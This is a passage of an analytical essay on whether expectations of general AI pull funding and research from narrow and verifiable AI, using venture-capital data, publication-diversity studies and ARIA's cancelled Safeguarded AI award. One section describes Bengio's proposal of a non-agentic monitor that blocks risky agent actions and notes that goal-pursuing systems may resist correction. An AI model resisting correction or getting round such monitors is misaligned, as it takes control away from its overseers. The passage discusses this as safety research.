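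The best reply is that researchers could keep AGI as a goal but define it better, as Hendrycks and colleagues try to do with their ten-part definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider this reply and admit that they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. But they point out that people often want the goal because it would unite the field behind one large project, and a better definition would not make that project less dominant.

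Their own historical example supports both sides. For decades, researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's models, while companies funded "expert systems", which follow rules that programmers write. This shows the danger of backing one approach, but the neglected approach was the more general one, and the expert systems were narrow. Funding several approaches would have protected deep learning then, and by the same reasoning it would protect narrow systems now.

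### Can anyone test a system that has no defined purpose?

Gebru and Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that nobody can test whether AGI is safe, because its makers intend it to do almost anything. A bridge can be tested for the loads it should carry, and a drug for the disease it should treat. Since Gebru and Torres think a system should not be built if its safety can't be tested, they want researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

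Gebru and Torres spend most of the paper on a different argument, tracing the motives for building AGI to a group of ideologies that they connect to the eugenics movement. Their point about testing does not depend on that history.

A system's scope affects how well it can be tested. If testers try a system 3,000 times and see no dangerous error, they can be about 95% confident that it makes fewer than one such error in 1,000 uses, but only if the trials resemble the uses. Someone testing software that reads chest X-rays can draw 3,000 images at random from the hospitals that will use it, but nobody can draw a fair sample of everything people will ask a general model to do over the next two years, partly because users keep inventing new requests.

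The reply is that people can test a general model for a specific use instead of testing the whole system. A hospital can try the model on the same 3,000 X-rays and forbid staff to use it for anything else. If the output is a formal proof, the proof checker Lean can check it. These methods work well if the model does only what the user asked, but less well if it acts by itself, because someone would also have to check what else it does. Narrow systems can also be hard to test, as self-driving cars show.

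Gebru and Torres give a good reason to prefer narrow systems when a mistake would be dangerous and nobody can check the output. But their argument about testing concerns only whether general AI is a good thing to build, and it would apply even if no narrow programme had lost funding.

### Machines that replace workers and machines that help them

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson object instead to general AI's aim of matching people. In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, they contrast "machine intelligence" with "machine usefulness", meaning technology that makes people more capable, such as Engelbart's computer mouse.

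Acemoglu and Johnson observe that a machine which does a job about as well as the worker it replaces saves the employer some wages but adds little to production. Self-checkout tills are an example, since customers now do much of the cashier's work. A tool that gives workers better information or lets them take on new tasks can raise both production and wages. Companies choose which kind to develop, and Acemoglu and Johnson argue that leaders who admire human-like machines put too much effort into machines that replace workers. By this reasoning, society would gain if some of that effort went into tools that help workers instead.

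Expectations play a large role in Acemoglu and Johnson's argument, because they think an influential vision of the future shapes what engineers build. But they also blame ordinary incentives. American taxes, for example, favour spending on machines over spending on workers, so a company might automate too much even if its managers had no expectations about AGI.

General models can also be useful tools. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers whose software used a general-purpose language model to suggest replies. Productivity rose by around 15% on average, and inexperienced workers gained the most. Self-checkout tills are extremely narrow, yet they still replace people. The book's argument therefore works better against some uses of AI than against general AI itself. A possible reply is that companies hoping to replace workers entirely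 within a few years have little reason to improve the tools those workers use, much as translation researchers once neglected aids for translators.

### Scientist AI and tool AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, wants a system that is general but has no goals of its own. He and his colleagues described this "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would have two parts, neither of which would act in the world. One would propose theories to explain what it observes and estimate how likely each is to be true. The other would use those theories to answer questions, also with probabilities.

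Bengio and colleagues argue that the worst dangers come from highly capable systems that pursue goals on their own, since these may resist correction. But science and medicine mostly need good explanations and predictions, which do not require goals. They therefore want much more research on systems that understand without acting, such as their proposed Scientist AI. They would also use Scientist AI to supervise other AI. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that chance was too high.

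Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, physicists who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, make a similar case for "tool AI". Tegmark uses the term for controllable AI that helps people achieve particular goals. Aguirre, in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, distinguishes between autonomy, generality and intelligence. He is most worried about systems that have all three to a high degree, and would accept powerful ones that lack at least one. Such systems include AlphaFold, which is highly capable at one task but has no autonomy, and self-driving cars, which have autonomy but little generality. A system that answers questions on any subject could also be a tool if it did not act by itself.

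One objection is that people can easily turn a tool into an agent. A user can repeatedly ask for the best next step towards a goal, carry it out and report the result, and a short program can do the same without the user. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would also outcompete tools commercially, because customers do not want to approve every step and a system that can choose its own experiments learns faster. Tegmark and Aguirre partly accept this, so they want governments to set limits instead of leaving the choice to the market.

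Neither proposal is mainly about narrow AI. If a laboratory moved money from agents to Scientist AI, it would still be paying for a general system. Scientist AI was also a research plan when Bengio and colleagues published it, so it resembles Oak Ridge's molten-salt reactor more than the Delta rocket. Nobody had yet built it, so companies could not have dropped it in favour of agents. People can reasonably complain that safer designs get too little money, but neglect of a promising idea does not meet the conditions for early defunding.

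### The bitter lesson

Critics of narrow AI often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the Canadian computer scientist Richard Sutton. He observed that researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but progress then slowed. Computing power kept getting cheaper, so simpler methods that could use more of it eventually did better. He named two, search and learning, and gave examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton concluded that researchers should work on general methods instead of trying to build in what people know.

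Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does not fit this division neatly. It used both search and human knowledge, so Sutton and Hassabis can each cite it in support of his view. Sutton credits the victory to search, because the computer examined vast numbers of positions. Hassabis told Abram that the intelligence was in the minds of the grandmasters and programmers, who had given the machine its rules for judging a position. He thought it absurd that a world-class chess program could not play noughts and crosses.

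DeepMind's AlphaZero is a clearer example. DeepMind gave it the rules of a game but no human games or advice. The first version played about 100,000 games against itself, more or less at random. DeepMind trained a second version on the results, had that version play itself, and repeated the process. After 16 or 17 rounds, AlphaZero was better than the world champion. Hassabis once watched it learn chess in a day. He could still compete with it at lunchtime, but by dinner it was better than any human player.

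This supports Sutton, but his lesson is about general methods, and people often quote it as if it were about general systems. A version of AlphaZero trained only on chess is a narrow system produced by a general method. AlphaFold also learned from data, although its designers built in some knowledge of geometry and evolution. Someone who fully accepts the lesson can still fund many narrow systems that learn instead of following hand-written rules.

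The lesson also applies poorly to tools for checking. People wrote Lean's kernel by hand, so others can read it and see why it accepts a proof. A learned model that was usually right about proofs could not replace it, however much computing power it used.

### Does general AI replace narrow tools or support them?

The laboratories' main answer to their critics is that general AI is the quickest route to the same benefits. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report on a Wall Street Journal interview, Hassabis in October repeated DeepMind's old plan to solve intelligence first and then everything else. This assumes that a general system will be good enough at each task, and that building it will take less time and money than building the narrow systems separately.

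The second assumption depends heavily on how many tasks there are. If a narrow system costs £200m and a general one costs £100bn, the general one is cheaper if it can replace more than 500 narrow systems. People thinking of a few urgent problems in medicine and energy will therefore favour narrow AI, while those thinking of every task in the economy will favour general AI. This calculation doesn't account for delay. A general system that is cheaper overall but takes fifteen years to arrive would not help a patient who needs a drug in five.

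Hassabis has not followed the plan strictly himself. He also leads Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of AlphaFold. 澎湃新闻 reports that the company raised $2.1bn in May 2026 and planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of the year. If general AI is two to three years away and drugs take about ten years to develop, most of Isomorphic's products would reach patients after general AI arrives. Its investors must either doubt the forecast or expect the company's specialised models, data and drugs to keep much of their value.

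The forecast even seems to have led Hassabis to spend more of his own time on narrow AI. In eNCA's *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026), he gives his view that AGI is "close at hand" as background to his decision in August to stop running DeepMind day to day. He became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and said the change would let him do more to speed up scientific breakthroughs, including at Isomorphic. One person's choice is weak evidence about an industry, but it shows that someone can expect general AI soon and respond by working more on a specialised use of it.

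Another defence is that people now build narrow tools from general models. In 2021 a large group of Stanford researchers coined the term "foundation model" for a model that its developers train on broad data and others adapt to particular tasks. A small company that wants software to sort insurance claims may have only a few thousand examples, which is too few to train a language model from scratch but can be enough to adapt an existing one. On this view, money for general models also pays for the most expensive part of many narrow tools, so a budget that divides AI into "general" and "narrow" will exaggerate the conflict between them.

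The defence works well for tools that depend on language but less well for AlphaFold 2, which learned from protein data and did not need an underlying chatbot. Hassabis's slower path involved sharing algorithms between general and narrow systems, which DeepMind could do without selling a general model to the public.

The Stanford group also recognised that every tool adapted from a shared platform can inherit the platform's faults. If a hospital's diagnostic program and the program that checks it come from the same general model, they may miss the same tumour, so a separately built narrow system would still be useful as a check.

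## What do money, research topics and staffing show?

If the expectation of general AI were taking money from narrower systems, funding for narrow or verifiable AI would fall in absolute terms, not just as a share of the total. The fall would follow a jump in expectations, such as the one after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It would also be larger in fields where people expect general models to compete, such as translation, than in other fields.

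Suppose yearly funding for narrow systems falls from £100m to £70m in the fields that general models threaten, and from £100m to £90m in the others. Higher interest rates or a recession would reduce funding in both groups, so we can use the £10m fall in the second group to estimate how much the first would have lost anyway, which leaves £20m to explain. A researcher would then have to check whether each cut came before general models had overtaken the narrow ones, and what reasons the funders gave. Public agencies sometimes publish their reasons, as the British research agency ARIA did for an £18m decision about verifiable AI, but companies rarely do.

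Most published figures are shares, and when total funding is growing, a falling share is weak evidence that a technology has lost money. If narrow systems get £40m out of £100m one year and £60m out of £600m a few years later, their share drops from 40% to 10%, although their funding has grown by half. Steady funding can also buy less over time. If a boom makes researchers and computing time 40% more expensive, a laboratory with an unchanged budget of £10m can buy only what £7.1m used to buy.

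### Venture capital since 2019

Start-ups worldwide raised $510bn in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217bn of this, or 43%, according to Crunchbase figures reported in *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (Riley, 2026). Funding for generative AI halved in the second quarter, to about $70bn. James (2026) notes in *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026* that a huge OpenAI round had raised the first-quarter total, and that the largest companies were turning to the stock market. Money they raise after listing their shares won't count as venture funding, so AI's share of venture capital could fall even if investors' views on general AI don't change.

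AI companies took $102bn of the $159bn in venture funding in the third quarter of 2026, or 64%, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). A year earlier the total was $97bn, and The Star's *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (2025) put AI's share at about 46%. Funding for all other companies therefore grew a little, from roughly $50bn to $57bn, although their share fell from about 54% to 36%.

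The American figures go back further. The *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), from the data company PitchBook and the American venture capital association NVCA, gives yearly totals for AI deals and for all deals. Subtracting the AI total from the overall total gives the money that went to everything else.

| Year | AI | Everything else | Share of everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $38bn | $118bn | 75% |
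| 2021 | $121bn | $237bn | 66% |
| 2022 | $84bn | $153bn | 64% |
| 2023 | $71bn | $96bn | 58% |
| 2024 | $116bn | $99bn | 46% |
| 2025 | $209bn | $110bn | 35% |
| First half of 2026 | $356bn | $57bn | 14% |

A general shortage of money explains the fall in non-AI funding between 2021 and 2023 better than an expected breakthrough does. Non-AI funding fell by 60% over those two years, but AI funding also fell, by 42%. Interest rates started to rise in March 2022, and more than half of the non-AI fall came that year, although ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November. Since 2023, non-AI funding has grown slightly while AI funding has grown very rapidly. NVCA (2026) puts AI's share at 82.7% of the $515.8bn that American start-ups raised in the first nine months of 2026. The remaining $89bn is slightly ahead of the 2025 pace.

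The fall is larger after adjusting for inflation. American prices rose by about a quarter between 2019 and 2025, so the $110bn of 2025 bought about a quarter less than the $118bn of 2019. Some of the difference is probably due to relabelling, since a company that called itself a software business in 2019 may well call itself an AI business now.

A few very large deals account for most of the recent change. AI's share of American venture money rose from 65.5% in 2025 to 86% in the first half of 2026, but its share of the number of deals stayed at about 43%. Funding from deals under $100m, the size a company building one narrow product is more likely to need, has held roughly steady, at about $94bn in 2024, $106bn in 2025 and $51bn in the first half of 2026.

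The money in the giant rounds might not otherwise have gone to narrow companies. American venture funds raised $108.5bn in the first nine months of 2026, about a fifth of what start-ups received. Much of the rest must have come from money that funds had raised earlier, or from other investors, such as technology companies and state investment funds, who might never have backed a small software firm.

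But small companies may have fewer investors to approach. NVCA reports that funds of $500m or more took 78% of the money that venture funds raised. It also reports that only 81 first-time funds finished raising money, which puts 2026 on course for the lowest number in a decade. If the large funds share one forecast, a project that needs an investor who doubts it will find it harder to get money, even though the total amount of venture money has never been larger.

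The report by PitchBook and NVCA includes some testimony about motive. Ginger Chambless of the bank J.P. Morgan attributes the concentration partly to AI companies' need for capital and partly to an industry consensus about "the wholesale impact of AI technology". The second reason is an expectation, though about AI in general. The investor Rick Zullo says that many companies that are growing and generating cash, but are out of fashion, "end up looking like zombies in venture portfolios". His firm invests in energy, insurance, retail and supply chains, so he has an interest in making this claim, but he also sees which companies later investors turn down.

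### Narrow systems inside the AI total

None of these totals separates general AI from narrow AI, and the meaning of "AI company" varies widely. OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) puts AI's share at 61 percent, while Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts it at just over a quarter for the same year. PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* notes that AI is becoming part of other industries, including biotechnology and climate technology. A company that uses a specialised model to design enzymes might therefore count towards AI's share, even though general AI is supposed to be taking money from companies like it.

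Some of the largest AI deals were for narrow systems. AltAssets' *AI megadeals helped global VC investment surge to record $330.9bn in Q1* (2026) lists $16bn for Waymo, the self-driving company, alongside $122bn for OpenAI, $30.6bn for Anthropic and $20bn for xAI. PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025) comes closer to separating general from narrow AI. It found that "horizontal" AI platforms, which serve many industries, received far more money than "vertical" applications, which serve one, but that the number of deals for vertical applications was accelerating. These categories are an imperfect match for general and narrow AI, because many vertical applications run on another company's general model.

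Individual companies are easier to classify. Isomorphic Labs, Hassabis's drug-design company, raised $600m in 2025 and $2.1bn in May 2026. According to Isomorphic Labs (2026), investors in the second round included its parent company, Alphabet, Singapore's state investor Temasek and the UK Sovereign AI Fund. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the claim, because the second round was more than three times the size of the first and funded a narrow scientific system when expectations of general AI were very high.

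Companies that combine AI with formal proof have also raised substantial funding. Harmonic, whose system writes proofs in Lean, raised $220m in two rounds in 2025. Axiom, which makes AxiomProver, raised $64m in 2025 and $200m in early 2026. Neither company existed before 2023, so this kind of funding has grown from almost nothing. General models are already good at mathematics, so if investors were abandoning narrow systems because they expected general AI, these two companies should have been among the first to have trouble raising money.

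The two companies' $484m is about 1/450 of the $217bn that OpenAI and Anthropic raised in six months. The comparison doesn't show that general AI took money from machine-checked proof, but it does suggest that doubling spending on such proof would cost relatively little. We also can't assume that the $484m is independent of the excitement about general AI, because Harmonic describes its goal as "mathematical superintelligence" and some of its investors may see it as a route to something broader. Universities do much of the other work on formal verification with public grants, which venture statistics leave out.

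Investors have also backed researchers who doubt that today's language models are the way to general AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raised about $1bn in March 2026 for AMI Labs, which builds "world models" that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings. Riley lists Ineffable Intelligence among the companies that raised at least $1bn in the second quarter. Its founder, David Silver, led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and wants systems to learn mainly from their own experience. These investments are evidence that one method has not taken all the money. But both companies want to build broadly capable systems, so their funding is little guide to investment in narrow AI.

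### Did climate technology and biotechnology pay for it?

Venture funding for climate technology fell by 28.5% between 2021 and 2025, according to PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Climate Tech VC Trends*, but venture capital as a whole fell by more, 31.9%. CTVC's *H1 2025 Climate Tech Investment* (2025) reported a 19% fall in the first half of 2025 and linked the failures of several companies to policy changes and the end of cheap money. It did not list AI as a cause of those failures.

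The AI boom then helped to reverse the fall. CTVC's *H1'26 climate tech funding up 55% to $26bn, thanks to data centers* (2026) attributes most of the recovery to data centres. According to ImpactAlpha's *AI power demand revives climate tech funding* (2026), developers of data centres that run on clean power received 34% of the funding, up from 3% a year earlier. Without them, climate funding would have grown by only about 5%. The number of deals fell by a quarter, to a five-year low. PitchBook's *Q1 2026 Climate Tech VC Trends* (2026) also credits international events and more settled US policy for the recovery.

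Clean electricity is a complement to AI because data centres need power, and its funding rose, as the formula for complements predicts. Latitude Media's *How the 2026 climate tech market is shaping up so far* (2026) reports that equity investment in carbon removal, however, fell by nearly half. Nobody expects a language model to remove carbon dioxide from the air, so investors were not leaving in the expectation that general AI would soon do the job better. They may have left because they expected a quicker return from data centres, but that would be ordinary competition for money.

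Biotechnology investors usually recover their money when a company sells shares to the public. The *Q3 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2025) found that few biotechnology companies were doing so, which can reduce funding for new companies whatever investors think about AI. PitchBook also reports that almost every field except AI stagnated in 2025. This could be because AI drew money away from the other fields, or because high interest rates hurt those fields while investors were excited enough about AI to keep funding it.

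### Measuring whether AI research has narrowed

Papers are a better guide than investment to what scientists work on, especially in universities. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (*A narrowing of AI research?*, 2020) downloaded 1.84 million papers from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review. They picked out the papers on AI and used a program to group words that often appear in the same abstracts into topics. One topic contained "proofs", "theorems" and "automated reasoning". They kept 557 topics after discarding those that were too generic or too hard to interpret.

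They then measured diversity in three ways. The first, balance, depends only on how evenly papers are spread over topics. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares, so a higher number means more concentration. The second, which the economist Martin Weitzman devised, depends only on how different the topics are from each other. The third, the Rao–Stirling index, uses both. It takes every pair of topics, multiplies their shares by the distance between them, and adds up the results:

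diversity = sum over all pairs of (share of topic i × share of topic j × distance between i and j)

Suppose a field has three topics: machine translation, image recognition and formal proof. The first two use similar methods, so the distance between them is 0.2, while formal proof is 0.9 from each. If each topic has a third of the papers, the index is 0.22. If translation and image recognition grow to 45% each and formal proof shrinks to 10%, the index falls to 0.12. Weitzman's measure does not change, because all three topics still exist and are as different as before.

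Klinger and colleagues found that balance and the Rao–Stirling index rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning took off, and then stopped rising in about 2017. The results were broadly the same when they used a wider definition of AI, a different program for finding topics, or equal numbers of papers from each year, though some versions showed a decline at the end. They see a tendency towards narrowing, although most of their graphs show diversity levelling off after a large increase.

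In random samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, those with an author at a company covered a less diverse range of topics on every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as online advertising, recommendation systems and the chips that train deep learning models. Researchers elsewhere wrote relatively more about medical scans, patients, and law and ethics.

The gap was less clear in a comparison of 188 individual organisations that allowed for the number of papers each had published. Companies' research was narrower in all twelve estimates that used balance or the Rao–Stirling index, but the difference was at least twice its standard error (a measure of uncertainty) in only three. Some of the narrowest organisations were universities, including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. These are among the most prestigious in AI and work closely with technology companies, so whether an organisation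 is a university or a company may matter less than whether it is a leading institution.

The study is limited evidence for early defunding because it ends in August 2020, before ChatGPT and most of the recent rise in expectations. It also compares deep learning with other methods, whereas the claim compares general systems with narrow ones, and AlphaFold is a narrow system that uses deep learning. The group of topics that included automated proof did fall as a share of AI papers, but the number of papers on those topics may still have risen. The field was growing fast, and 60% of all the AI papers dated from after 2018. Researchers also had a good reason to move to deep learning, which already recognised images and speech better than the older methods did.

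Later studies measured slightly different things. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% a year earlier. If companies still have narrower interests than universities, their growing share would narrow the field, but the figure counts models, not topics. In January 2026, Hao, Xu, Li and Evans published a study of 41.3 million natural science papers in *Nature*. Research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% smaller than research that did not, apparently because AI draws scientists towards questions with plenty of data. For most of the period studied, that AI was narrow, so paying for more systems like AlphaFold would not necessarily make science more varied.

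### Reorganisations at Google, Meta and Microsoft

In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the new unit would help ensure "the bold and responsible development of general AI". Companies seldom say so openly that they are reorganising because they expect general AI. But the merger came less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and Google would probably have merged the laboratories just to catch up with OpenAI.

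Google DeepMind kept publishing narrow scientific models after the merger. It published the weather model GraphCast in November 2023, AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 and AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA, in June 2025. The first two may have owed much to decisions made before the merger, since a paper can appear years after the work is funded. AlphaGenome is better evidence that narrow research continued, because it came out more than two years after the merger. Outsiders cannot see how many people and chips, if any, these projects lost to Gemini, the laboratory's general-purpose model.

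Meta's protein team fits the complaint more closely. Its roughly a dozen scientists built ESMFold, which predicts protein structures faster than AlphaFold but less accurately. They used it to publish more than 600 million predictions. Meta closed the team in spring 2023. The Financial Times, which first reported the closure that August, described it as part of a shift towards AI that makes money.

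ESMFold was certainly a viable alternative, and no general model could do its job. But the closure is weak evidence that expected breakthroughs divert money. Meta was cutting more than 20,000 jobs at the time, and a protein database brought in no revenue, so a shortage of money and the search for immediate profit explain the decision without any forecast about general AI. The loss to science was also smaller than it might have been, because AlphaFold's predictions were already free and Meta had published ESMFold's code. Other funders kept the work going. Several of the scientists founded a company, EvolutionaryScale, which raised $142m in 2024. In November 2025 its team joined Biohub, a research organisation that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, funds with his wife, Priscilla Chan.

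Expectations probably played a larger part in Meta's later changes. In 2025 it set up a new group to pursue "superintelligence" and offered some researchers extraordinary pay to join. That October it cut about 600 jobs from its other AI teams, including its long-standing research laboratory, while still hiring for the new group. Managers said smaller teams would make decisions faster. The changes are good evidence that a company moved its resources towards more ambitious AI, but poor evidence about narrow AI, because the older laboratory also worked on general methods.

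Microsoft's medical system, MAI-DxO, is hard to classify as spending on either expected breakthroughs or slower, more controllable technologies. It has a narrow purpose, diagnosing patients by asking questions and ordering tests, but it consists of instructions for a general-purpose language model. The model plays five doctors, who keep a list of likely diagnoses, choose the next test, argue against the leading diagnosis, watch the cost and check for inconsistencies. The company can replace the model when a better one comes out.

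In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science* and summarised it in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. On very hard simulated cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference works. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. People already knew the correct diagnoses, so they could check the system's answers much as they would check a specialised program's.

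If hospitals stop buying older diagnostic programs now, it will be because the new system is better. This would count as early defunding only if they had stopped several years ago, before anything better was available.

### What AI researchers said they wanted

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a report by a panel of 24 researchers, who also surveyed 475 people (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder, 67% of the respondents were academics and 53% lived in North America. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 19% worked for companies.

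When asked about priorities, 77% of respondents chose "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23% chose "the direct pursuit of AGI". Neither option mentioned narrow AI, although people sometimes cite the result as a vote for it. Someone building a general-purpose model could choose the first option if they believed that their model did more good than harm. The question was also about what researchers should prioritize, and a person can hold a firm view on that without thinking that any particular project has lost money.

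The sample limits the result further. About 90 of the 475 respondents worked for companies, although companies make most of the leading models and decide where most computing power goes. Respondents may also have cared more about the subject than people who did not answer.

In the same survey, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing approaches would produce AGI. So most of them did not share the expectation that was attracting investors. General models have improved a great deal since then, and some respondents may have changed their minds. But if expectations were moving resources in early 2025, they were probably mainly those of investors and executives. A researcher who doubted the forecast could still have joined a company that believed it, because those companies had the best computers and paid the highest salaries. Finding out how often that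 happened would require asking researchers whether they had left a narrow project in the past few years, and why.

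## What happened to verifiable AI when general AI came faster than expected?

Companies rarely say why they drop a narrow project, but ARIA, a British government research agency, explained one such decision in detail. In November 2025 it called off an £18m award for a team that would have trained AI systems to prove that their own plans were safe. The official in charge expected general models to be able to do much of this work soon. In mathematics, general models overtook a system that wrote machine-checked proofs, and about a year later they were writing such proofs themselves.

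### ARIA's original plan

The award was part of Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme that David Dalrymple designed. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) wanted a guarantee that covered every plausible situation, even if it was only probabilistic. He explained that he did not want to rely on testing because testers cannot anticipate everything that users will ask a model or every program they will connect it to. He thought such guarantees received very little research money because most people believed they were impossible, or would take too long to be worthwhile when the latest general models could be used directly.

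His plan combined the world model, specification and verifier from the first section. Suppose a company wants an AI to balance supply and demand on an electricity grid.

1. Experts, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid, including how demand varies and how equipment fails. People audit every change to the model.
2. The experts write a specification of what counts as safe. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000.
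3. An AI produces a controller for the grid, together with a proof that the controller meets the specification. A separate program checks the proof, and the company uses the controller only if the proof passes.

In symbols, the proof has to show that

P(harm | C) ≤ p, for every starting condition C that the model allows

The plan relies on answers often being much easier to check than to find. A computer may need years to find the two prime factors of a very large number, but anyone can check them by multiplying. Similarly, a powerful but untrusted AI can search for a proof, because a small, trusted program will reject an invalid one.

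Dalrymple hoped that the programme would also change international politics. In a simplified model, he treated governments and companies as players deciding whether to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with such guarantees. He concluded that they might all agree to this if it made the world safe from dangerous AI within fifteen years and they could meanwhile earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would bring them.

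### The £18m award

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), an April call for proposals, describes the specialised AI. Up to five teams would share £1m and spend three and a half months writing detailed plans. One non-profit organisation would then receive £18m to adapt an existing general model. It would train versions of the model to write mathematical descriptions of the world, reason consistently from them, verify that a plan was safe, and control a system while keeping a safer backup in case verification failed.

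ARIA already suspected that general progress in AI might overtake this work. It asked applicants to predict how their results would improve over two years, taking that progress into account, and warned that it might fund none of them.

Applications for the £18m closed on 1 October. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. He also cited METR, a non-profit that measures AI models by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks they can complete. The last four or five models had exceeded expectations on that measure too.

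Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably not select any team, because he now expected many of the abilities "to come online soon by default". ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they should not stop the competition immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

METR's results were good evidence that general models were improving at programming, but they did not show that a model could describe an electricity grid mathematically or prove a controller safe. Dalrymple's extrapolation was right about proofs. Less than a year later, general models could write machine-checked proofs millions of lines long, as the mathematics below shows. There is less public evidence that they can train controllers for physical systems and prove those controllers safe.

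### Where the money went

ARIA kept the £18m in the programme. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and reports in the May 2026 thesis *Safeguarded AI* that the agency moved the money to verification tools. Researchers are developing a common language for describing systems as different as software and power stations, and a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. They are also building ways for people to inspect specifications and find hidden assumptions in them. Ammann wants large groups of AI agents to use these tools to produce software and designs that come with proofs.

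Ammann's second reason for changing the programme is that international agreement on Dalrymple's scheme had become less likely to come in time, so ARIA turned to making society more resilient to powerful AI. This explains the programme's new aims better than it explains the cancelled award, which Ammann attributes to the pace of AI progress. But the lower chance of an agreement also weakened the case for the award, because a demonstration of specially trained, provably safe AI was worth more when it might have persuaded governments to sign one.

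ARIA then made a second cut by cancelling a planned call for projects that would apply the methods to physical systems such as energy networks, and concentrated on cybersecurity, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. Existing projects could finish. One project's team, working on the supply of medicines, had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how drugs reach patients.

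The programme had assumed that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available, and ARIA said that progress had proved this wrong. The second cut therefore responded more to something that had already happened than to a forecast. By December 2026 ARIA was inviting proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs, which a separate team would attack to look for weaknesses.

### Does the cancelled award pass the test?

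Nobody had built the specialised AI when ARIA cancelled the award, so, like Oak Ridge's molten-salt reactor, it was not a live alternative. But the decision meets the second condition, because ARIA acted before general models had the abilities it wanted. It also meets the third condition more clearly than any other case here, because the official who made the decision publicly gave the forecast as his reason almost immediately.

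Whether the specialised AI would have been worth its cost depends mainly on how soon general models could replace it. Suppose the team had needed two years, and its work had become worthless once general models caught up. With an expected wait of ten years before that happened, the work would have needed to produce benefits of about £3.6m a year to repay £18m, at a 5% discount rate. With an expected wait of one year, it would have needed to produce about £154m a year. Under the shorter forecast, cancelling was reasonable unless ARIA thought some of the work would remain useful after general models caught up.

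The specialised AI was largely a substitute for general models, while verification tools like Lean are a complement to them. Dalrymple expected AI companies to use the tools for training, because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of sample tests. ARIA's shift of money to the tools therefore fits the earlier formula, under which a funder who hears that a breakthrough is close should move money to the technology that gains from it.

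ARIA may still have lost something, because it had wanted the winning organisation to set an example in security and governance, and it will now depend on models from companies whose governance it cannot choose. This dependence is less serious with a proof checker, which rejects faulty proofs no matter who trained the model. But the checker cannot help if a company withdraws its model or raises the price.

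### From AlphaProof to gold medals in prose

Google DeepMind built AlphaProof to write proofs in Lean. DeepMind used a language model to translate a large collection of ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them and learned from every proof that Lean accepted, so people didn't have to check its work.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a second DeepMind system solved a geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, the top of the silver range. But people had to translate the problems into Lean, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

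In July 2025, general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. They read the problems in English, wrote their answers in ordinary prose, and finished within the students' time limit. Mathematicians could follow the arguments without learning the proof language Lean, and the models could work in areas of mathematics that Lean's library did not yet cover.

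However, people once again had to check the answers. The contest's graders marked Google's solutions, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. That is easy for six problems, but not for hundreds of long research papers. A mistake in a prose proof can also look convincing, which is the danger Bar-Hillel saw in smooth but unreliable translations.

DeepMind's general model scored higher in the contest, worked faster and did not need a translator, so DeepMind had good reason to switch to it without any forecast. The switch was therefore not early defunding. DeepMind also did not abandon AlphaProof's approach, and its researchers published the method in *Nature* that November.

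Prose models soon lost the advantage they had gained over AlphaProof, because other companies kept improving Lean systems. Harmonic's system solved five of the six problems at the same 2025 Olympiad. Axiom's scored a perfect 120 on that year's Putnam, a difficult contest for North American undergraduates, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, which summarises Axiom's own account. The best student scored 110 and the best model working in prose scored 103.

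### Checking returns in 2026

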